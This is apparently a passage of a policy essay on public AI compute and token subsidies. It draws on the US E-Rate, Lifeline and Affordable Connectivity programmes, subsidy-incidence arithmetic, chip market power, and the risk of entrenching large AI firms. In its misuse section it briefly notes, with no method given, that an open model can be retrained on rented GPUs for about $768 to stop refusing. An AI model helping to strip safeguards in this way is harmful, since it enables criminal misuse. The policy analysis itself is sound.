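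Goolsbee and Guryan estimated that by the final year they studied, schools had about 68 percent more internet-connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the E-Rate subsidy. An earlier version of their study put the increase in connected classrooms at 66 percent, and Chicago Booth's *Closing the Digital Divide* equates that to bringing investment forward by about four years. So the subsidy did much more than pay for connections that schools would have bought at the same time anyway. But Goolsbee and Guryan found no significant effect on test scores.

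Two or three years may be too short for teachers to change their lessons, but later studies found much the same. Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten (2019) examined every public high school in North Carolina from 2000 to 2013 and found no link between the size of the subsidy and scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. The FCC had cited a North Carolina school district's experience when it decided to expand E-Rate. Tecza, in *Do Broadband Subsidies for Schools Improve Students Performance*, looked separately at funding for equipment and for internet service in Florida schools, and found at most a tiny relationship with the grades the state gave schools between 2016 and 2019.

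Test scores don't reflect some of the benefits. digiLEARN's *Are slow internet connections holding back American schools?* points out that schools need the internet for administration and online exams, and pupils may also learn to find information, which a mathematics test doesn't measure. Still, E-Rate's supporters promised better education, and a good connection alone did not noticeably improve it.

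E-Rate generally doesn't pay for pupils' computers, teaching software or training in how to use them, so a school could get a 90 percent discount on its connection and have too little money left to use it well. An AI programme for schools could have the same problem if it spent its whole budget on tokens. Estonia's AI Leap, which includes teacher training, seems a better model, though training doesn't guarantee higher scores either.

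Adults may not want training in digital skills. In an FCC trial of internet discounts for poor households in 2013 and 2014, many participants in one project gave up a further $10 a month in savings or a free computer to avoid a class, according to a 2016 study by Scott Wallsten. Optional help when someone gets stuck might work better than a compulsory course. Cheap access can clearly benefit people who already know what they need it for. George Zuo's 2021 study of Internet Essentials, the cable company Comcast's $10 monthly plan for poor families, found that the plan raised employment among those eligible.

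### Lifeline and the people who would have subscribed anyway

Lifeline's record is hard to judge from the number of people enrolled, because most poor households would pay for a telephone without it. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the FCC for never evaluating how much Lifeline increased telephone subscriptions. Studies the GAO reviewed suggested that most poor households would keep their service even if the price rose.

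Olga Ukhaneva, an economist then at Georgetown University, estimated in 2015 that only about one in eight Lifeline households had a telephone because of the subsidy. The cost of each additional household with a telephone is the yearly subsidy divided by that share:

$9.25 × 12 / (1/8) = $888 a year

The same discount looks cheap at $111 per household enrolled. An earlier study by Daniel Ackerberg and colleagues found that reducing the one-time connection charge got more households connected per dollar than reducing the monthly bill. Less of the money goes to people who already have a telephone, since they don't need a new connection.

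The other seven households still benefit, because they have $9.25 more each month for food or rent. That is a good result if the programme is meant to relieve poverty, but if it is meant to connect people, seven-eighths of its money goes to households that don't need it to stay connected. This problem would be larger for a universal AI credit, because rich people would also receive it and because free chatbots already exist. If one in eight recipients of a $10 monthly credit used AI only because of it, each additional user would cost $960 a year.

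Stricter eligibility checks would reduce subsidy spending but also exclude some people who need help, while looser checks make fraud easier. After the Lifeline phone subsidy expanded to prepaid mobile phones, companies earned money for each customer they enrolled and had little reason to look for duplicates. Yearly spending rose from about $800 million in 2008 to over $2 billion in 2012. That year, the FCC ordered a national database to identify households receiving more than one discount.

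### The end of the Affordable Connectivity Program

In November 2021 Congress created the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), a larger internet subsidy outside the Universal Service Fund. It gave eligible households up to $30 a month, or $75 on tribal lands, and up to $100 towards a laptop or tablet. Households with incomes of up to twice the poverty line could join. Congress provided $14.2 billion but no permanent funding.

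More than 23 million households had enrolled in the Affordable Connectivity Program by early 2024. At $30 a month each, their discounts would have cost $8.3 billion a year, slightly more than the entire Universal Service Fund. The FCC stopped accepting applications in February, paid the last full discount in April and ended the programme on 1 June, after bills to extend it failed to pass. The households had met every condition but lost the benefit because the money ran out. Lifeline survived because the law requires telecommunications companies to keep paying for it.

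In an FCC survey shortly before the programme ended, 77 percent of recipients said that losing the discount would make them change their plan or drop internet service. The losses that companies later reported were smaller. Charter, a cable company with about 5 million customers in the programme, estimated that it lost around 200,000 internet customers, or 4 percent of those in the programme, in the third quarter of 2024 because the discount ended, with further losses in other quarters. Verizon attributed the loss of about 410,000 prepaid wireless customers in the second quarter to the programme's end.

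These numbers are consistent with the Lifeline research, since most of Charter's subsidised customers evidently valued the internet enough to pay for it. But Charter also tried to keep them with offers such as a free mobile line for a year, and some probably moved to cheaper plans or cut other spending. Company accounts don't record what households went without to stay online, such as meals, and they leave out people who would have joined later. In the same FCC survey, 68 percent of recipients said they previously had no internet service or only inconsistent service, so the programme had probably reached many people who had trouble paying.

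A government that offers free AI and then withdraws it could see similarly mixed results. Many people would return to a free commercial service, but those who had come to rely on the better public version for work or benefit claims would have to pay or do without. A reserve that could fund the service for a year after its withdrawal was announced would at least give them time to prepare.

### Deciding what counts as basic

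The 1996 act describes universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the FCC must review as technology changes. The FCC has to consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether most residential customers have already chosen to buy it. The second criterion keeps the fund from paying for fads, but it also means poor households get help with a new technology only after most other people have it. Lifeline, for example, didn't cover stand-alone internet service until 2016.

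Under such a test, basic chatbots might soon qualify as widely used, but agents that complete long tasks would not qualify until later, even if people who could afford them were already gaining an advantage. The FCC probably couldn't add either to the existing list unless Congress changed the law, because the act defines universal service in terms of telecommunications, and chatbots, like cloud computing, are information services.

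The standard of service also has to keep up with typical use. For most of its purposes, the FCC defined broadband as a download speed of 25 megabits per second in 2015 and 100 in 2024. Lifeline's minimum for mobile data was meant to adjust automatically, using a formula based on what typical customers consumed. In 2020 this would have raised the monthly minimum from 3 gigabytes to 11.75. Companies said they couldn't provide that much for a $9.25 subsidy without charging customers who had been getting the service free, and the FCC set the minimum at 4.5 gigabytes.

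The discount has been $9.25 since 2012, and inflation has reduced its value by roughly 30 percent. A law that guaranteed AI about a year behind the best available model would create the same conflict if it fixed the payment but let the standard rise. Congress would need to adjust the payment and the standard together, or let the agency buy the required service at any price and accept a less predictable bill.

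## Whether guaranteed access spreads power or strengthens incumbents

Lifeline and E-Rate pay telephone and internet companies to serve people who might otherwise go without, so the money helps both households and their suppliers. A guarantee of computing power would usually support its suppliers too. A large AI or cloud company has some power over prices, what its customers may build or say with its products, and the direction of frontier research. An entitlement can reduce one of these kinds of power without changing the others.

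A legal-aid charity that receives free tokens for a commercial model no longer has to worry about the price. But the developer can still change the model, forbid some uses or close the account, and the charity has no influence over what the developer trains next.

### Using AI and controlling it

Goodman makes a similar point in her reply to Zuckerberg. She draws on the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who argued in the 1980s that new technology could spread freedom if governments did not centralise control of it. But Pool accepted that people's freedom to publish might depend on rules requiring network owners to carry everyone's material.

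A supplier can also control its customers without writing rules for them because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, technical design can work like regulation. If a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids some uses, a user can break the licence, but if the model is available only through an interface, the user can't get at the weights to modify them.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people may come to need AI to take part in society, while a handful of companies control the interfaces. A universal entitlement could speed this up. Once every resident has a free AI assistant, a benefits office has a reason to close its counter, and someone whose account is suspended by the company may then be unable to claim benefits.

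In science, the use of AI models is already spreading faster than control over them. *Open Science, Closed Models* examined 104,226 papers that cite AI models. The number of these papers per year almost tripled between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025. The share that used a model without changing it rose from 17.8 to 21.4 percent, while the share that modified or built on one fell from 17.0 to 14.9 percent.

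The shift was largest in papers written entirely by researchers in the Global South (a group that excludes China). Among those that used or built on a model, the share relying on one available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 to 10 percent. For papers from China alone, the share was 3 percent in the later period, the lowest of any group. Free tokens for researchers in poorer countries would probably increase both their use of AI and their dependence on its suppliers. That may still be worthwhile for a clinic with no engineers, which could do little with a model's weights.

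### Who keeps a subsidy when chips are scarce

Subsidy incidence is how a subsidy's benefit is divided between buyers and sellers after prices adjust. It depends on each side's elasticity, which measures how strongly that side responds to price. If chip owners supply 2 percent more hours when rents rise 10 percent, the supply elasticity is 0.2. If customers want 8 percent more hours when rents fall 10 percent, the size of the demand elasticity is 0.8.

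Imagine a competitive market in which a chip rents for $10 an hour and the government pays every customer $1 for each hour. Customers now want more hours, but owners have few to add, so the price rises. The increase in what sellers receive and the decrease in what buyers pay must add up to $1. Both changes must also raise the number of hours by the same percentage, or the market would not balance. These two conditions give

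buyers' share = eS / (eS + eD) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20 percent

where eS and eD are the sizes of the supply and demand elasticities. The market price rises to $10.80 and customers pay $9.80 after the subsidy. Chip owners therefore keep 80 cents of every dollar, and total use goes up by only 1.6 percent.

The elasticities are illustrative, but the market was tight in November 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. She also said that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch, according to 王 and 谭 (2026), in *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*. Kress has an interest in describing demand as strong, but other price data also show high rents. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*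 (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. That is a little over $4 for the computing power of one H100, about twice the illustrative $2 in the examples above, so a public budget would buy about half as many hours.

Buyers keep more of the subsidy when owners can respond to higher prices by adding chips. The table keeps the demand elasticity at 0.8.

| Supply elasticity | Possible situation | Buyers keep | Sellers keep |
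|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every chip is busy and no more can arrive | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.2 | Owners can bring back a few old or idle chips | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.8 | Some new data centres open early | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 3.2 | Owners can build freely within the period | 80 percent | 20 percent |

Capacity is growing fast. Nvidia now expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal year 2028, and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. But growth alone doesn't help buyers. If Nvidia would have delivered the same chips without the subsidy, then the subsidy has not increased supply, and owners still keep most of the money. More encouragingly, 王 and 谭 report that Nvidia raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390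 billion in a single quarter, which suggests that strong demand leads to more production after a delay.

When an analyst asked how Nvidia shares out scarce chips, Kress talked about land, electricity and buildings. A government that wants voucher holders to keep more of their subsidy could therefore speed up permits and grid connections, so that data center owners can add capacity sooner.

### Small programmes and cheap tokens

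Most existing programmes subsidise only a few customers, which changes who pays. Suppose the government gives the $1 subsidy on one chip-hour in every 100, and all customers respond to price in the same way. The market price rises by only 0.8 cents, so the subsidised customer keeps more than 99 cents. The customers using the other 99 hours pay 0.8 cents more for each, or 79 cents in total, and chip owners again gain 80 cents. A small voucher scheme can look like an excellent deal for its recipients because the other customers don't notice that they are paying for much of it.

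A programme that shares out machines the public already owns avoids this effect. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* observes that the American pilot's funding allowed it to expand access only through existing GPUs. The pilot therefore put little pressure on market rents, but it left other scientists with fewer hours on those machines.

Tokens have become cheaper while chips have become more expensive. Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. Weekly token traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, was 35 times what it had been a year earlier. Kress believes lower prices led people to use far more AI, which increased demand for chips. A token credit would add to that demand. If token prices kept falling, recipients might conclude that they had received the full subsidy,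 even though part of it had gone to chip owners through higher rents.

### Market power and bulk purchase

The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to set the price. But one developer might alone control a popular model and have plenty of chips. Suppose it costs the developer $2 to produce a million tokens, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $10. The most profitable price is $6, halfway between $2 and $10. If the government pays customers $1 per million tokens, demand reaches zero at $11 instead, and the most profitable price rises to $6.50. Customers then pay $5.50 after the subsidy, 50 cents less than before, so they keep half of it.

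If several developers had sold the same tokens at cost, the price would have stayed at $2 and customers would have kept the whole dollar. The monopolist's half depends on straight-line demand, and customers can keep more or less under other demand patterns. More chips will therefore not be enough to deliver a subsidy to users if one company controls the model they want.

Judging by its accounts, Nvidia has a good deal of market power. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. It kept 67 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for production, research and administration. Nvidia could afford to sell to public programmes at a discount, but it has little reason to while other customers are waiting.

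A government can sometimes get a better price by buying in bulk, as India did when private cloud companies competed to supply its GPUs. Bulk buying works less well when one supplier dominates and supply is short. Kress said that Nvidia charges its customers the same prices and checks before shipping that the data centre can take the equipment and that the project is funded. Some of the more than 20 officials and experts Davies and Vipra interviewed said that a government asking specifically for AI hardware has fewer possible suppliers and less bargaining power.

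A long-term public order for unbuilt computing capacity may do more good than a discount. When a customer lacks an investment-grade credit rating, Nvidia may ask whether anyone has already agreed to rent the finished data centre. A five-year public contract could meet that requirement and help a new cloud company get the chips it needs to compete with the hyperscalers. The largest AI companies already get help of this kind. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity.

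### The case that public access helps the largest companies

Critics warned of entrenchment before the American research cloud existed. In a comment to the task force planning it, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research organisations, said that the only realistic suppliers in the short or medium term were the large technology companies. These companies owned the software and research tools as well as the chips, so the government would be paying them to extend their control of the field. The two organisations also noted that Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired the national commission promoting the plan, and that its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

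The comment quotes John Etchemendy of Stanford University, a supporter of the research cloud, who called building a supercomputer centre "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. If the government followed that advice, it would keep renting computing power. AI Now and Data & Society wanted to spend the money on scholarships and research into the harms of AI. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical after the pilot opened, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

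The pilot has partly borne out their prediction. According to Davies and Vipra, it combined $30 million in federal funding with $80 million in private contributions, almost three-quarters of the total. But those contributions were largely donations, so taxpayers were not paying the companies for them. The prediction that no independent infrastructure was possible also proved too strong. By March 2025, more projects were using government resources than industry's, and Britain and the EU have since opened large public machines.

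Public ownership has done less to reduce dependence on Nvidia, which supplied the main chips for JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Empire AI, as well as the 512 chips that South Korea is lending to its free AI services. Cambridge's Dawn, which uses Intel chips, is an exception. The UK and EU therefore depend less on hyperscalers than they would under a voucher scheme, but about as much on Nvidia. Davies and Vipra add that many governments rely on hardware companies to teach their staff the software, which makes it harder to change suppliers.

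Still, public programmes add very little to Nvidia's revenue. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion during the quarter, or about $1.2 billion a day. South Korea's planned purchase of 13,000 GPUs for $1.1 billion equals less than one day's sales. Orders this small give a single government little leverage over the company.

### Donated credits and political protection

A donated cloud credit can cost the donor much less than its face value, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Scientists who use the credit also learn the donor's tools. A laboratory that spends two years writing software for one company's cloud may stay there after the credit runs out, because moving would take its engineers months.

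*Open Science, Closed Models* provides some evidence on which models recipients use. About 82 percent of papers without identified funding relied mainly on a model with public weights. Among otherwise similar papers, those that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to do so. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to do so, and slightly more likely to build on a model. The study suggests this is because researchers can run any available model on a donated GPU but can spend credits only on the donor's platform.

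These differences are modest, and credits may not have caused them. A scientist who already wants to use a closed model has good reason to ask its developer for credits. Recipients also used larger models, which explains about half of the gap. Among papers with complete information on the authors' countries, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers mentioned credits. The data also cover only the work that the credits supported, not what the same researchers used afterwards, so they can't show whether the credits created a lasting habit.

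When the American internet subsidy ended, most of the subsidized customers of Charter, an internet provider, stayed, which suggests how valuable such customers can be. Many would have paid without the discount, but some had probably first subscribed because of it. An AI company could gain in the same way if its free users later became subscribers.

Companies that provide a public service may also become harder to regulate. University leaders might ask a regulator not to impose a heavy fine on a cloud company that supports 172 research projects, even if the company never threatens to withdraw. AT&T used its promise of universal service to defend its monopoly. Corporate suppliers to the American research cloud also have representatives on the committee that assigns projects to machines, so they meet regularly with the officials who run it.

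There is less evidence for this kind of protection than there is on who supplies the chips. The European Commission placed new duties on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services even though European public bodies use them. A government is probably freer to act if it can move its users to another supplier within a few weeks, which is a practical reason to spread a programme over several suppliers.

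### Creating an alternative supplier

Defenders of public access can accept much of this criticism and still support programmes that give users an alternative to private suppliers. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) calls for states to take a leading role in building AI for the common good. A public supplier could push private companies to offer better terms, even to people who never use the public service.

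Suppose a university rents chips from a cloud company at $4 an hour, and a public centre offers similar time for $3. The company has to reduce its price to about $3 or lose the university's business. The university can credibly threaten to leave only if the public centre has hours to spare, so a nine-month queue would give it no leverage. In a severe shortage, the company may let the university leave and rent the chips to somebody else for $4. The public centre then protects the university from the high price without reducing it for anyone else.

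The Rural Electrification Administration obtained cheaper wholesale power partly because it could finance a rival plant, though it rarely had to. To make a similar threat believable, a government would need enough staff, electricity and ready buildings to expand its own computing capacity.

Recent chip rents also weaken Etchemendy's argument against public ownership. A university that bought Hopper chips when they were new now pays mainly for electricity and staff, while one that leased them may have to pay up to twice the original rent to renew. The purchased chips are ageing, but they remain useful for much research because the median foundation-model paper used only four GPUs. The case for ownership would be weaker if rents fell sharply.

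Portable credits, which people can spend with any certified provider, weaken any single company's hold over its customers. If a provider raises its price or bans a lawful use, customers can switch. The credits don't relieve a general shortage, because every provider needs the same scarce chips, and they help little if only one company offers a model good enough for the job.

Open models spread power over what people build and say. Anyone with suitable chips can modify them, and their developers can't withdraw them from people who already have copies. But the owners of the chips still get paid. Goodman cites a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that identified access to compute as a chokepoint for innovation with open models. In June 2025 Common Wealth, a British think tank, argued that American cloud companies dominate cloud computing and so benefit even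 when DeepSeek and other Chinese developers succeed. Lovén's proposal to combine open models with public compute would reduce dependence on both model developers and cloud companies.

Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy and to the computing time they give away. Davies and Vipra suggest that public centres use part of their capacity to test hardware from smaller firms and choose modular equipment that works with other suppliers' products. They also suggest that independent advisers help allocate resources and that officials wait for a period before taking jobs at the companies involved. Regulators might require fair access to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which much AI work depends. One drawback of these measures is that a centre with too many kinds of chip is difficult to run.

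Users should face conditions too, because a company can train a model on public machines and keep all the profit. Davies and Vipra found that governments rarely ask for a share of profits or equity in return. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes government efforts to provide compute to organisations that create public goods. A public centre could require recipients either to publish their results and models or to pay the market price. This would keep more of the benefit public, though a start-up might reasonably refuse to give away its only valuable product.

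### Who decides the direction of frontier research

Even well-designed access programmes are far too small to challenge the leading laboratories. JUPITER's 24,000 chips have about 1.4 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle that keeps the leaders ahead. A company that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance trains better models, which attract more customers, and their payments finance the next data centre. Giving everyone a small allotment doesn't interrupt this cycle, and if people spend it on the leaders' models, it adds to those companies' revenue.

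Altman's illustrative allotment of 40 percent of the world's tokens would be large enough that serving everyone's questions could leave fewer chips for training new models, which might slow frontier research. But the public would have no more say in the direction of that research, since OpenAI would still decide what GPT-8 should be even if people used their tokens for GPT-7.

A government could influence frontier AI more by giving one public team most of a large machine, but this would leave less for hundreds of smaller projects. It could also focus on helping researchers scrutinize companies' claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* examines whether universities can still test these claims without depending on those companies. Public chips let researchers test open models thoroughly, but testing closed models also requires permission.

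### Misuse and withheld models

Wide access can help people check powerful companies and governments, but it can also help criminals. In *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts told the British government that it would have to manage the risks of AI progress as well as pursue its benefits. The extra risk from an entitlement depends mainly on what it provides. A chatbot's operator can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but someone with chip time and an open model can retrain the model to stop refusing.

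If this retraining takes eight H100s for one day, it costs $768 at $4 per GPU-hour, which a serious criminal can already afford. A subsidy for small jobs would therefore add less risk than it might seem to. Anonymous, resellable credits are more worrying than a discount, because investigators could not easily trace who used them. A research cloud whose operators know the users and have read their proposals is much safer, though someone could still misdescribe a project.

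The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* recommends rewarding responsible practices with access to public computing. For example, a computing centre could ask a team to test a biology model for dangerous uses before publishing its weights. The centre should scale such checks to the risk, so that a linguist training a small translation model doesn't spend weeks on forms designed for more dangerous projects.

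Checks on users also give the government power over them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI can concentrate power in a state as well as in companies, including through surveillance. An official who can read a newspaper's prompts may learn about its sources, and one who can suspend its account could delay a story. A public programme could reduce this danger by letting users choose among several operators, limiting what the operators record, and letting users appeal to an independent body before they lose access.

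An entitlement to compute also doesn't give people access to models that developers withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software. Those organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. A hospital outside the group couldn't have run the model even with a million free GPU-hours, because it didn't have the weights. A token allowance wouldn't have helped either, since Anthropic wasn't selling the model to the public.

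On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Most people therefore waited about two months for this class of model and then got a more limited version. A guarantee of AI a year behind the best available would have allowed both the delay and the limits.

The restriction was probably sensible, because attackers could have used the model before hospitals and water companies had repaired their systems. But it also let a private company choose who could prepare first. A law could instead have a public agency set the criteria for early access and hear appeals from organisations the developer leaves out. The agency would have to decide quickly, and every organisation it added would increase the chance of a leak.

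### Design features and their likely effects

The table shows the likely direction of each feature's effect in isolation. Scarcity can weaken the effects on price, and a programme that combines several features may have different effects.

| Design feature | Prices | What others may build or say | Frontier research | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for one company's models | Strengthens that company | Strengthens that company | Slightly strengthens it through extra revenue | The company's safeguards apply |
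| Credits that any certified provider accepts | Weakens single providers, but chip owners gain in a shortage | Weakens single providers | Little change | Depends on the least careful provider |
| Publicly owned chips | Protects users from rising rents | Weakens cloud companies and strengthens the public operator | Slightly more independent research | The operator has to check users |
| Open models on public chips | Weakens model developers | Spreads power to users | More outside scrutiny of open models | Users can remove safeguards |
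| Long-term public orders from new cloud companies | Weakens hyperscalers once the capacity opens | Gives users more suppliers | Little change | Little change |
| Freely resellable credits | Lets large buyers collect the credits | Moves access to those who can pay | May help well-funded developers | Makes users harder to trace |
| Company representatives on allocation committees | May favour existing suppliers | Strengthens suppliers | May favour research that suits them | Suppliers can share safety knowledge |
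| Publicly set criteria for early access to withheld models | Little change | Weakens the developer's control | Little change | Helps defenders, but each addition raises the risk of a leak |
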